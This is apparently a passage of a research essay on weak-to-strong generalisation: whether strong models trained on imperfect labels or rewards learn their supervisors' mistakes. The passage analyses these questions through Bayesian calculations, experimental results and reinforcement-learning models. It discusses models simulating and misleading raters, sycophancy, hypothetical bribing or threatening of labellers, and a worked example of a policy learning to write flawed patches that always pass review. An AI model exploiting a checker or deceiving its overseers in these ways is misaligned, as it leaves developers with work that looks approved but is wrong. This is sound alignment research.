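Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a version of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which represents what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the resulting behavior, $\pi = p(R)$, and has to infer $p$ and $R$ from it.

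The reviewer who passes every patch with the database flaw might want safe code but have a blind spot. He might instead want exactly the verdicts he gives and never make a mistake. He might want nothing and give his verdicts out of habit, or he might want unsafe code but always act like someone who wants safe code and has the blind spot. All four explanations predict the same verdict on every patch, so no number of verdicts can show which is correct.

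The obvious response is to choose the simplest explanation, and Armstrong and Mindermann show why this doesn't work. Let $K$ be the length of the shortest program that describes something. Any pair $(p, R)$ that explains the behavior can also generate it, since you only have to run the planner on the reward function. So

$$K(\pi) \le K(p, R) + c,$$

where $c$ is a constant that doesn't depend on the person. In the other direction, a few extra lines of code turn a description of the behavior into the explanation that the person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what he does. Write $p^*$ for the perfectly rational planner and $R_\pi$ for the reward function that values exactly this behavior. Then

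$$K(p^*, R_\pi) \le K(\pi) + c'.$$

The absurd explanation is therefore within a fixed number of bits of the simplest one possible. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible explanation, which has no such guarantee, is probably more complex because it contains information about the person's biases that his behavior alone doesn't determine.

An observer therefore needs further assumptions. People make them constantly; for example, we assume that someone who trips didn't want to fall. A model trained on human writing may have learned many of the same assumptions. Developers could also add some deliberately, for instance by modelling what an evaluator believed when he gave his verdict. The theorem rules out inference from behavior and simplicity alone, but it doesn't show that the further assumptions are hard to supply.

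It also matters less for questions of fact. Whether a patch lets an attacker into the database doesn't depend on what the reviewer wants, and a security team could find out by attacking a test copy. When a system is supposed to learn someone's preferences, there may be no comparable test.

### How many labels would it take?

A short calculation shows when a Bayesian learner that starts out favoring the truth would switch to predicting its supervisor. The learner gives each hypothesis a starting weight, which halves with each extra bit needed to describe the hypothesis. When a label arrives, the learner multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis assigned to the label.

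Suppose the labels are "safe" or "unsafe", and the supervisor gets 10% of them wrong. Hypothesis A is that the labels are the truth plus 10% random error. Hypothesis B includes an account of how the supervisor goes wrong. It predicts his labels with only 2% error, but takes 10,000 more bits to describe, or about 1,250 characters of plain text. So A starts with a weight $2^{10{,}000}$ times as large as B's.

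If a hypothesis predicts labels with error rate $e$, and assigns its probabilities accordingly, the average cost of encoding each label is

$$H(e) = -e\log_2 e - (1-e)\log_2(1-e)$$

bits. This comes to 0.469 bits for A and 0.141 for B, so B gains about 0.328 bits on A with each label. It draws level after

$$n = \frac{10{,}000}{H(0.10)-H(0.02)} \approx 30{,}500$$

labels. To see where the gain comes from, take 1,000 labels of which 100 are wrong, and suppose that B predicts 80 of the wrong ones and misses 20.

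| Labels | Number | B's gain per label (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 900 | 0.12 | 111 |
| Wrong, and B predicts the error | 80 | 3.29 | 263 |
| Wrong, and B misses the error | 20 | −2.32 | −46 |
| All | 1,000 | 0.33 | 328 |

Most of B's advantage comes from the 80 errors it predicts. Once B overtakes A, the learner switches quickly. By 35,000 labels, the odds in favor of B are typically around $2^{1{,}460}$ to 1, and the learner answers as the supervisor would. If the supervisor's errors were random, B's error rate would also be 10%, the denominator would be zero, and A would keep its lead no matter how many labels the learner received.

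The numbers are illustrative, and the result depends on several assumptions about the learner. It has to be able to represent B, weigh hypotheses by their length, compare them exactly, and count every label as independent evidence at full weight. It also has to answer by predicting the next label. This last assumption matters because B may well contain the truth as a component, since the shortest way to describe someone's mistakes is often to say how they differ from the right answer. A learner could then represent the truth and still give the supervisor's answer, as the human simulator does.

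### Why a trained network might not switch

Training a neural network starts from one set of internal settings and adjusts them in small steps, rather than weighing a list of hypotheses against each other, so it might never reach B even if B would fit the labels better. The essay *Weak-To-Strong Generalization* (2025) compares this to learning from a textbook full of typos. A student who only considers grammatical sentences can't learn to predict the typos, so they learn roughly what a corrected edition would have taught.

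The same essay points out that a student can be more capable than its supervisor and still be unable to imitate it exactly. For example, a computer needs much more power than an old video game console to emulate it faithfully. A student might similarly need to be far stronger than its supervisor to copy all of the supervisor's mistakes. The essay predicts that a sufficiently strong student with enough data will eventually be able to do this. It also notes that human students often learn to guess what the teacher wants to hear without being vastly more capable than the teacher.

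The comparison with emulators is less reassuring for simple errors, because a student can pick up one of a reviewer's blind spots without imitating everything else about the reviewer. Suppose a reviewer misjudges 20% of patches, the database flaw explains all of these errors, and describing the flaw takes 100 extra bits. A Bayesian learner would gain 0.72 bits per patch by learning the flaw, so it would switch to predicting the reviewer's errors after about 140 patches.

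The amount of data matters too. After 10,000 labels in the original example, B has made up only about 3,280 of the 10,000 bits, so the learner still strongly favors A. Developers who stop there get a student that has learned the task but not the supervisor's habits. Early stopping, or ending training before the model fits the data as closely as it could, may have a similar effect if the network learns the task before the errors. This seems likely when the errors are rare and complicated. But if a reviewer passes any patch with tidy formatting, that habit may be easier to learn than code security, and a network could learn it first.

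*Weak-To-Strong Generalization* proposes limiting the supervisor's total influence on the student. Giving every label less weight only delays the switch. At half weight, B would catch up with A after about 61,000 labels instead of 30,500. But if later labels count for less and less, the combined weight of all the labels can stay below a fixed limit no matter how many there are. With a limit equivalent to 20,000 full-weight labels, B would make up about 6,550 bits on average and never catch up with A.

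The essay only sketches this proposal and describes its formal details as rushed. Choosing the limit would also be difficult, since it requires some idea of how common and predictable the supervisor's errors are. If the limit is too high, the student learns the errors anyway, and if it is too low, the student may not learn the task.

### What difference does pretraining make?

Developers first train a language model to predict an enormous amount of text (pretraining), then adjust it with human feedback. In the discussion that followed *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, Zack M. Davis had Simplicia argue that this favors a model that reasons as people do over one that reasons about people. Most of the model's abilities come from pretraining, and the feedback only has to shift it towards doing what people ask. A model that can explain how bribery works learned this from text about bribery,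 which doesn't imply that it is trying to bribe anyone.

The Bayesian calculation only partly supports Simplicia. If B consists of the truth plus an account of the supervisor's habits, pretraining that makes the truth easier to describe shortens both hypotheses by the same amount, so the 10,000-bit difference and the crossing at 30,500 labels stay the same. But the student needs fewer labels to learn the task. If it needs 500 instead of 20,000, developers can stop long before the supervisor's habits become worth learning.

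A commenter replying in Doomimir's voice argued that pretraining also makes raters easier to exploit. Human text contains many examples of people's mistakes, including product reviews by people who missed a defect and reports on security flaws that several programmers overlooked. A model that has already learned how people make mistakes needs much less additional information to predict its supervisor's errors. The table shows how many labels B would then need to match A, whose error rate remains 10%.

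| Extra description for B | B predicts labels with 2% error | With 5% error | With 8% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 bits | 30,500 | 54,800 | 150,000 |
| 1,000 bits | 3,050 | 5,480 | 15,000 |
| 100 bits | 305 | 548 | 1,500 |

If pretraining reduces the extra description needed to model the supervisor from 10,000 bits to 100, a few hundred labels could be enough for training to favor that model. After 1,500 labels, training would favor even a model that predicts only a small part of the supervisor's errors.

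Simplicia asked why GPT-4 didn't bribe or threaten its labellers, since it could clearly think of doing so. The commenter replied that bribes and threats from a chatbot don't work very well. He recalled a Boy Scout exercise in which each participant had to persuade a partner to open a closed fist. As far as he remembered, only two succeeded, one by handing over a real dollar and the commenter himself by tricking his partner into thinking the exercise had ended. Empty promises and threats failed. If raters are similar, we can infer little from the absence of bribes, and a model that had learned their weaknesses would be more likely to mislead them in ways they didn't notice.

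Simplicia expected some sycophancy, or telling raters what they want to hear, but found it much less frightening than a model that threatens people. The commenter had also heard from people who work with RLHF that larger models exploit rater mistakes more. This was hearsay, so Simplicia reasonably asked for details. GPT-4 is now an old model, and its good behavior is weak evidence about more capable ones.

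Pretraining therefore reduces the number of labels needed to learn the task, and probably also the number needed to learn the supervisor's errors. First principles don't show which number falls further, and the answer may vary by task. Researchers can investigate this by training strong models on labels from weaker ones and counting how many of the weaker models' errors the strong models copy.

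## Do strong models copy the errors of weak supervisors in experiments?

Researchers can measure whether a strong student learns its supervisor's mistakes if they know which labels are wrong. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI ran the first large experiment of this kind in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). (The 2025 essay that compared supervision to a textbook full of typos has the same title.) Nobody can yet test how people would supervise a model far more capable than they are, so the team used a small language model as the supervisor and a much larger one as the student.

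### Measuring what the student recovers

The researchers first trained a small model on half of a dataset, with true answers. The small model then labelled the other half, and they trained a large model on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on true answers and used its accuracy as the ceiling. The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as pretraining the smallest.

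Students usually did better than their supervisors, which Burns and colleagues call weak-to-strong generalisation. They measure it by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}.$$

A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as if every label had been correct.

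One of their smaller experiments makes a convenient example. The supervisor is AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, which labels 56.6% of the test photographs correctly. The student is a simple classifier built on DINO, a network that learned about images without any labels. It reaches 60.7% when it trains on AlexNet's labels and 63.7% when it trains on the true ones, so

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{60.7 - 56.6}{63.7 - 56.6} = \frac{4.1}{7.1} \approx 58\%.$$

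With a more powerful version of DINO, the student reaches 64.2% and the ceiling rises to 74.9%. The student is more accurate, but the PGR is only about 42% because the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling is wider. PGR also doesn't show which of the supervisor's errors the student copied, so finding that out requires other measurements.

### Language tasks, chess and reward models

The main experiments covered 22 language datasets, chess puzzles, and the comparisons between chatbot answers that OpenAI used to train reward models for ChatGPT. The team turned each language dataset into yes-or-no questions on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment. The table shows the results of ordinary training on the weak labels.

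| Task | PGR | As the student grows |
|---|---|---|
| Language datasets | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes over 40% when the two models are close in size | Falls |
| Reward modelling | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% | Little improvement |

The poor result for reward modelling matters most for alignment, because RLHF depends on reward models. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF will probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work. They couldn't explain why the language tasks went so much better. Part of the reason may be that the student model already represents those tasks more clearly. First training the student to predict the text of the chatbot conversations, without preference labels, raised the PGR for reward modelling by roughly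 10 to 20 percentage points.

The "true" labels for reward modelling are human preferences. A high PGR on this task would show that the student had recovered the raters' preferences from a small model's poor imitation of them, but not that the raters were right. Where the raters made mistakes, a student that reproduced them would be scored as correct.

### Letting the student disagree

Ordinary training penalises the student whenever it departs from the supervisor's label. The team's most successful remedy on language tasks, an auxiliary confidence loss, adds a reward for trusting its own judgment. If $w$ is the probability that the supervisor gives to "yes", and $s$ is the student's own current verdict, rounded to 1 for "yes" or 0 for "no", the student trains towards

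$$(1-\alpha)\,w + \alpha\,s.$$

Suppose the supervisor assigns an 80% probability that a code patch is safe, but the student assigns a probability below 50%. In ordinary training the target is 80%, so the student's estimate moves towards the supervisor's. With $\alpha = 0.75$, which the team used for the largest students, the target is $0.25 \times 0.8 = 20\%$, and training makes the student more confident that the patch is unsafe. The weight $\alpha$ starts at zero and rises during the first fifth of training, so the student has some time to learn the task from the supervisor's labels before its own predictions start to override them.

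This method raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. The students also copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. However, the method could reinforce the student's existing answers, whether right or wrong. It did slightly worse than ordinary training for smaller students, and Burns and colleagues found no method that worked in every setting.

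The result gives some support to the ordinary-learning reading, since researchers had used similar losses against noisy labels for years. But other methods for handling noisy labels helped little in the team's preliminary tests. A loss function designed to tolerate noisy labels did no better than the standard one, and neither did several ways of limiting how closely the student could fit the data. Keeping only the labels that the supervisor was most confident about helped when labels were around 60% accurate, but not when they were 70% to 80% accurate. The team didn't tune these methods thoroughly, so the failures are weak evidence.

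Another approach is to train only on easy cases, where the supervisor is reliable, and hope the student works out the hard ones. Large models often did well on language tasks after training only on easy examples. In chess, students trained on correct solutions to easy puzzles improved on average, but on the hardest puzzles they did about as well as, or slightly worse than, the same models without this training. So even a supervisor that makes no mistakes on the cases it labels may not teach the student enough.

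### The same error rate with different errors

The erratic reviewer and the reviewer with the blind spot both misjudged 20% of code patches. If a student trained on true labels would judge every patch correctly, the erratic reviewer's student has a PGR of 1 and the other reviewer's student has a PGR of 0. Burns and colleagues tested this contrast in an appendix by keeping the share of wrong labels fixed and changing only which labels were wrong. This test is more informative about the disagreement between the two readings than the headline results are.

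In the first of these experiments, they built students that could copy their supervisors exactly. They took a medium-sized model from the GPT-4 family and recorded its internal representation of each question in SciQ, a set of science questions. Each representation is a long list of numbers. The supervisor was a simple classifier that used only the first part of the list. The student was the same kind of classifier but used more of the list, so it could copy the supervisor by ignoring the extra numbers. The supervisor trained on 10,000 questions with true answers and then labelled 13,000 more for the student.

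These students hardly improved on their supervisor. They agreed with it much more often than it was right, so they had learned many of its mistakes. The team then replaced the supervisor's labels with true labels and flipped enough of them at random to match the supervisor's accuracy. Students trained on these labels were far more accurate than the labels themselves. They had no way to predict which labels were wrong, so they learned the correct answers instead.

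The team also combined the two kinds of error by randomly flipping some of the labels from a supervisor that used the first 300 numbers. A student that could use the whole list recovered roughly the accuracy the supervisor had before the flipping. It had removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

This affects how we should interpret a positive PGR. Suppose a supervisor is right 80% of the time and someone flips a fifth of its labels at random. The labels are now right 68% of the time, since $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$. A student that removes all the random flips and copies every one of the supervisor's own mistakes gets back to 80%. If the ceiling is 100%, we would measure its improvement over the labels as

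$$\frac{80 - 68}{100 - 68} = 37.5\%.$$

That looks like decent weak-to-strong generalisation, but the student hasn't corrected any systematic errors. Some of the gains in the main experiments could have arisen this way, because a small model's mistakes probably include some with no pattern the student can learn.

### Long questions and visible answers

In a second experiment, the team returned to full language models and made several sets of labels for each language dataset, all as accurate as a real weak supervisor's. One set had random errors. Others had errors on the longest questions, the shortest questions, the questions the ceiling model was least sure about, or the questions it answered correctly with the most confidence.

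The students' results and their progress during training varied enormously between these sets. With random errors, students often improved throughout training. With a real weak model's errors, they often improved at first, then got worse as they learned its mistakes. Students learned the errors much faster when they fell on the longest questions. This fits the Bayesian calculation, since "wrong on long questions" is about as simple as an error pattern can be.

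Finally, the team made copying trivial by including the supervisor's label in every question. They worded it as an opinion that the answer was correct or incorrect, then asked what the student thought. The table gives the average PGR across tasks.

| Training method | Original questions | Questions that include the supervisor's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | about 0.2 | 0.002 |
| With the confidence loss | about 0.8 | 0.046 |

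Weak-to-strong generalisation almost disappeared. Neither the student's knowledge of the subject nor the accuracy of the labels had changed, so the difference must come from how easy the supervisor was to copy. The confidence loss still helped on several tasks, but its average is uncertain, with a reported margin of ±0.108.

This is an extreme case, because no real supervisor writes their verdict into the question. The experiment shows what to expect from a student that can predict its supervisor almost perfectly, but not how close any actual model is to doing so. Still, proponents of the alignment-specific reading can cite it as a direct demonstration that a student may learn to give the supervisor's answer even when it knows the right one or could work it out.

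### Why larger students copied less

In the main experiments, students also learned some of their supervisors' errors. Burns and colleagues found that the student's rate of agreement with the supervisor was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. If a supervisor is right on 70% of questions and a student agrees with it on 85%, the two must give the same wrong answer on at least 15%.

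Students learned the task first and the errors later, roughly as expected under the ordinary-learning reading. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often peaked and started to fall before it had seen the whole training set once. On language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have improved the PGR by about 15 percentage points. But the researchers could find that moment only by checking the student against the true answers. Choosing the stopping point by agreement with the supervisor's labels gained about a third as much.

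Surprisingly, larger students copied the supervisor's errors less often than smaller ones did, even though they had more capacity to imitate it and ordinary training rewarded them for doing so. This is the best evidence in the paper against the idea that greater capability automatically leads to more copying. The team notes that earlier researchers had also found it surprisingly hard to get one network to reproduce another's predictions, even when the imitating network was large enough to do so.

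Burns and colleagues nevertheless warn that future models with human supervisors may not behave the same way. The students in these experiments had learned about people from pretraining, but they had no comparable reason to learn how a small language model gets questions about ethics or science wrong. It might therefore be much easier for a future model to become a human simulator than it was for these students to imitate small models. If so, the experiments make weak supervision look better than it is.

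They also point out that the students' pretraining data probably included many of the tasks in some form, along with good answers written by people. A superhuman model would have no superhuman examples to learn from, so its best abilities could be harder to bring out. The experiment with AlexNet partly addresses this concern, because DINO was pretrained without category labels and the students built on it still outperformed their supervisor. The experiment doesn't address the concern about imitation, because DINO's pretraining gave it no more basis for predicting its supervisor's errors than the language models had.

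I find the warning persuasive as a reason for doubt, but it's a conjecture about models that the team hadn't tested.

 The paper doesn't measure how well its students could predict the mistakes of people.

### How much of the student's error is copied?

The people who argued over the digit experiment also argued over this one. The commenter who thought predictable errors wouldn't obviously lead to catastrophe pointed out that students kept improving as they got larger, even with the same weak supervisor. The critic replied with a rough estimate, based on numbers read off the paper's graphs, of how many of a student's mistakes came from the supervisor.

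In the critic's example, the supervisor answers 60 of every 100 questions correctly. The student matches about 90% of those correct answers, so it makes 6 mistakes that it didn't copy from the supervisor. It also repeats the supervisor's wrong answer on about 70% of the other 40 questions, which adds 28 mistakes. The critic attributed these 28 of the student's 34 mistakes to learning the supervisor's errors, so on this account copying was already the main limit on the student's accuracy.

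Another commenter objected that the two models would share many errors anyway, because models with similar designs and training data tend to do badly on the same hard questions. Attributing all 28 mistakes to the supervisor assumes that a student trained on true labels would have answered all 40 of those questions correctly. When the two models are about the same size, they make very similar predictions, but a student trained on true labels would also closely resemble the supervisor, so it would make many of the same errors without the weak labels.

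PGR makes the objection more precise. The critic's student is right on 66 questions, 6 more than its supervisor. If we knew the student's PGR, we could work out the ceiling, and then how many of its mistakes true labels would have prevented.

| PGR | Ceiling | Mistakes, out of 34, that true labels would prevent |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | 94% | 28 |
| 25% | 84% | 18 |
| 50% | 72% | 6 |

The critic's figure of 28 is correct only if the ceiling is about 94%. With a PGR of 25%, roughly the median for the smallest supervisor and largest student, the weak labels would account for about half the student's mistakes. The calculation is rough because the critic picked 70% as a middle value from a range that depends heavily on the student's size. But it suggests copied errors were a substantial part of the problem in some settings and a small part in others.

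### Which errors does theory say a student will inherit?

Later theoretical work explains why some errors pass to the student and others don't. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) reviews an earlier result about misfit, the average squared disagreement between student and supervisor. Under certain assumptions, the student's squared error is at most the supervisor's squared error minus the misfit. For example, if the supervisor's squared error is 5 and the misfit is 2, the student's is at most 3. A student that copies its supervisor perfectly has no misfit, so the result doesn't guarantee that it will improve on the supervisor.

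A student's disagreement with its supervisor isn't always good. In the simplest version, the student can represent the true answer, and it learns the closest match to the supervisor's labels that it can represent. It disagrees only where it can't reproduce the labels, and what it can't reproduce must be error, since it can represent the true answer. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) reaches a related conclusion for a type of linear model, in which the student inherits the supervisor's errors in full for the patterns it learns and filters out much of the remaining error.

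*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) gives an example in which equally accurate supervisors produce very different students. The supervisors' average squared error is 5 in both cases, but the student's is 3 in one case and 6 in the other. These figures follow if the supervisor's error has two parts, of size 4 and 1, and the student would have an error of 2 even with perfect labels. A student that can represent only the small part has a total error of $2 + 1 = 3$. A student that can represent only the large part has a total error of $2 + 4 = 6$, which is worse than its supervisor's.

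They also prove that unlabelled data can't always tell us which case we are in. In one of their examples, two situations look identical to anyone who has only the inputs, the supervisors' answers and the trained students. Yet a student that learns from the first supervisor does better than that supervisor in one situation and worse in the other. A limited number of correct labels can be enough to distinguish the two situations, and the number needed depends on how much uncertainty remains about the choice of supervisor, not on the complexity of the student. This helps developers who can get some reliable labels, but not where nobody can judge the answers. The proofs also cover only students that learn in a linear way, which excludes ordinary fine-tuning of a whole language model.

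Most explanations rely on a limit on what the student absorbs. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three that earlier researchers proposed: the student has more capacity than the supervisor, trains with stronger or different regularisation, or stops training before it has fully learned the errors. Developers control the last two, so they could try to preserve them as models improve. It's less clear whether extra capacity would keep helping if it also let the student represent the supervisor's mistakes.

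Theorists have also disagreed about how much better methods can help. *A Statistical Framework for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Somerstep, Polo and colleagues, 2024) proved that simple fine-tuning on weak labels has fundamental limits, and proposed overcoming them by refining the labels with the strong model's own knowledge. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) showed that, under common assumptions, refinement also leaves some error that can't be removed. An ideal method would do better, but it may require an impractical amount of computation.

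### Replications and newer experiments

Weak-to-strong generalisation itself seems easy to reproduce. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, used a model with half a billion parameters to supervise one with eight billion, and the student did better than its supervisor on all 21 language datasets where there was room to improve. *A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning* (Ye, Xiao and Hui, 2025) also found the effect in all three of those subjects, which are closer to the work developers want models to do.

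The benefit of the confidence loss was harder to confirm. In EleutherAI's experiment it beat ordinary training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average improvement wasn't statistically significant. This is consistent with the OpenAI result, which showed little benefit for models of about this size. Having the student relabel its own training data didn't help consistently, and removing the labels that looked most suspicious generally made results worse. EleutherAI's interpretation of weak-to-strong generalisation is similar to the Bayesian calculation. EleutherAI adds that developers would still need a more reliable source of answers to check that a student had generalised as intended.

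Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied the shared errors at the heart of the forum dispute. Simply counting how often two models are right or wrong together would be misleading, because accurate models do this often by chance. Two models that are each 90% accurate, with independent errors, are both right or both wrong on 82% of questions. If the observed figure is 91%, the overlap beyond chance is

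$$\frac{0.91 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} = 0.5,$$

or half the largest possible excess. Their own measure extends this formula to distinguish between different wrong answers and to account for how confident each model is.

Across 12 pairs of models and 15 datasets, students gained more from weak supervision on tasks where they differed more from their supervisors. This makes sense if each model has learned things that the other hasn't. Goel and colleagues also found that the mistakes of more capable models are becoming more alike. This is consistent with larger students copying fewer errors in the OpenAI experiment, because that experiment compared large models with small ones, while this trend concerns capable models compared with each other. If developers use one capable model to supervise another, the two may already make some of the same mistakes before training begins.

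Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied spurious correlations as a source of systematic error. A standard example is a classifier that learns to tell cows from camels partly by the background, because most cows in its training photographs stand in pastures and most camels in deserts. Photographs that break the pattern form a minority group. They varied the size of the minority group both in the data that trained the supervisor and in the data that the supervisor then labelled for the student.

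Liu and colleagues' theory predicts that the student will outperform its supervisor, given enough labels, when the minority group has the same share in both datasets. When the shares differ, the student's advantage tends to shrink with the square of the difference, and it can disappear even with unlimited labels. Experiments on image datasets supported the theory. So more data doesn't always overcome a supervisor's bias, contrary to what the ordinary-learning reading might suggest. Liu and colleagues also found a fairly conventional remedy. Retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about, with a loss function that tolerates noisy labels, gave substantial gains over ordinary weak-to-strong training and didn't require anyone to identify the minority group.

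Their theory assumes that the supervisor could learn the task perfectly with enough data. It therefore describes a supervisor with too little experience, or the wrong kind. It doesn't describe one who can't understand the work, such as a person checking a proof that's beyond them.

Several newer methods try to identify which weak labels to trust. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) trains a student on labels from several weak supervisors and adjusts the weight of each supervisor during training. The most accurate supervisor usually ended up with the most weight, although the student had no information about the supervisors' accuracy. Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, train a classifier to recognise questions that the strong model can already answer, and use the strong model's own answers for those. *Trust Functions* (2026)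 uses a small set of correct labels to learn to predict, from the supervisor's internal activity, when the supervisor is likely to be right. It then trains the student only on the labels predicted to be right.

These methods should help least with an error that all the available judges share.

The supervisors in these experiments are models or artificial rules for choosing which labels to corrupt. None of them measures how many mistakes a stronger student learns from people labeling tasks that are too hard for them. Burns and colleagues suggested a version of this in 2023, with eight- and nine-year-old children supervising the strongest available models. Adults could check the children's labels, so the researchers would know which ones were wrong. Unlike the students in the OpenAI experiment, the student would have been trained on a lot of text by and about people like its supervisors.

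## Why does optimising a noisy reward differ from learning from noisy labels?

In the weak-to-strong experiments, the supervisor labelled every question before the student trained on any of them. The student could learn the supervisor's mistakes, but it couldn't cause more of them. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes the outputs that the supervisor judges. If a wrong output gets a high reward, training makes similar outputs more common, so the supervisor sees more of the cases it misjudges.

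Suppose a reviewer never notices a flaw that appears in 1% of a collection of patches, and his other mistakes are random. A model that learns to judge patches from his verdicts will end up wrong about that 1%, but longer training won't make the flaw more common in the collection. Now suppose another model writes the patches and earns a reward each time he approves one. The flaw may start out in 1% of its patches, but it can become more common during training if flawed patches earn more reward than the alternatives.

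### When every wrong answer has the same chance of passing

Let the true reward $r$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A checker accepts a wrong answer with probability $a$, its false-positive rate, and rejects a correct one with probability $b$, its false-negative rate. If these rates are the same for every answer, the expected proxy reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{proxy} \mid r] = (1-b)\,r + a\,(1-r) = a + (1-a-b)\,r.$$

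The errors add a constant to the average reward and shrink the gap between correct and wrong answers from 1 to $1-a-b$. A policy's average reward is then $a$ plus $(1-a-b)$ times its accuracy. If $a+b$ is below 1, correct answers still earn more on average, and the policy can raise its average reward only by being correct more often. If $a+b$ is above 1, wrong answers earn more on average.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives this relation and uses it to correct the reward, much as Natarajan and colleagues corrected the penalty for noisy labels. The correction subtracts $a$ from the proxy reward and divides the result by $1-a-b$. With $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.2$, an accepted answer receives about 1.29 and a rejected one about −0.14, so the corrected reward averages exactly 1 for correct answers and 0 for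 wrong ones.

Many training methods would cancel this correction. They sample several answers to the same question, subtract the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divide by the spread, which removes any added constant or change of scale. Cai and colleagues therefore skip this normalisation and use the corrected reward directly in the policy update.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how a method of this kind behaves over time. If $p$ is the share of wrong answers, their model predicts

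$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{1-a-b}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ is the spread of the rewards. Wrong answers die out if $a+b$ is below 1 and take over if it is above 1, and their experiments on programming tasks reproduced this boundary. Below it, the errors affect the speed of learning but not the end point. With the same $a$ and $b$ as before, and half the answers wrong, learning is about 70% as fast as with a perfect checker.

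The delay gets worse towards the end. With a perfect checker, the share of wrong answers eventually falls in proportion to $1/t^2$, but if the checker rejects some correct answers, it falls in proportion to $1/t$. Reducing the share of wrong answers by a factor of 100 then takes 100 times as long, instead of 10 times as long.

The penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point is usually KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, multiplied by a weight $\beta$. The policy that best balances reward against this penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability times $e^{\text{expected reward}/\beta}$. Suppose half the answers start out correct and $\beta$ is 0.25. A perfect checker brings accuracy to 98.2%, while the noisy one brings it to 94.3%, because the policy moves less when the gap in expected reward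 between correct and incorrect answers is smaller. Random errors can therefore lower final accuracy too, and *Checking the Checkers* reaches the same conclusion for training with a fixed budget and a KL penalty.

### When some wrong answers pass more often

The derivation assumes that the checker is equally likely to approve every kind of wrong answer. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that real checkers can violate this assumption, for instance when a particular phrase makes approval more likely.

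In the patch-writing example, the reviewer approves 90% of correct patches, 5% of those that are wrong in ordinary ways, and every patch with the flaw he never notices. At the start, 50% of the model's patches are correct, 49% are wrong in ordinary ways, and 1% have the unnoticed flaw. The table applies the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. A larger $1/\beta$ means a weaker penalty and so stronger optimisation.

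| $1/\beta$ | Correct | Wrong, with the unnoticed flaw | Wrong in other ways | Approved by the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (starting policy) | 50% | 1% | 49% | 48% |
| 5 | 96% | 3% | 1% | 89% |
| 20 | 87% | 13% | 0% | 91% |
| 40 | 48% | 52% | 0% | 95% |
| 80 | 2% | 98% | 0% | 99.8% |

Approval rises all the way down the table, while accuracy rises and then collapses. Accuracy improves at first because the quickest way to raise approval is to replace ordinary mistakes with correct patches. Once those mistakes are gone, the only way left to gain reward is to replace correct patches, which pass 90% of the time, with flawed ones that always pass.

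An audit of the starting policy would give little warning, because it would show a false-positive rate of about 7% and a false-negative rate of 10%, which add up to far less than 1. But the false-positive rate is an average over the wrong patches the policy currently writes, and by the last row nearly all of those have the flaw. *Checking the Checkers* likewise concludes that measuring a checker's accuracy once is not enough, because the accuracy can change as the policy does.

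The policy learns to favour a kind of wrong answer over correct answers when its chance of passing is higher than $1-b$, which is 90% here. If the reviewer caught the flaw half the time, the policy would eventually favour correct patches. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) reports a similar change in a language model, which stopped exploiting one checker's error when the error occurred only half the time. Wrong answers that pass less often can still do harm on problems the policy can't solve. If every answer it can produce is wrong, moving from answers that pass 5% of the time to answers that pass 50% raises its reward tenfold and leaves its accuracy at zero.

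The policy must also produce a patch with the flaw before training can reinforce it. In the model that Rad and colleagues use, training can't create an answer that starts with zero probability. They discuss this as a limit on learning correct answers, but it should apply equally to answers that exploit the checker. The KL penalty gives less protection against a flaw that is merely rare than one might expect. If 1% of the starting patches have the flaw, flawed patches become as common as correct ones when $1/\beta$ is about 39. If one in a billion has it, this happens at about 200. In practice, though, a training run that samples a few million patches would probably never produce a flaw that rare.

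### Keeping the answers that pass

Developers can also optimise against a checker without training the policy at all. They generate many answers and keep one that passes. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the share of accepted answers that are correct. If a share $q$ of attempts is correct, it is

$$\frac{(1-b)\,q}{(1-b)\,q + a\,(1-q)}.$$

Suppose the checker accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones, whatever they contain. The table shows what happens to 1,000 attempts.

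| Attempts that are correct | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 40 | 83% |
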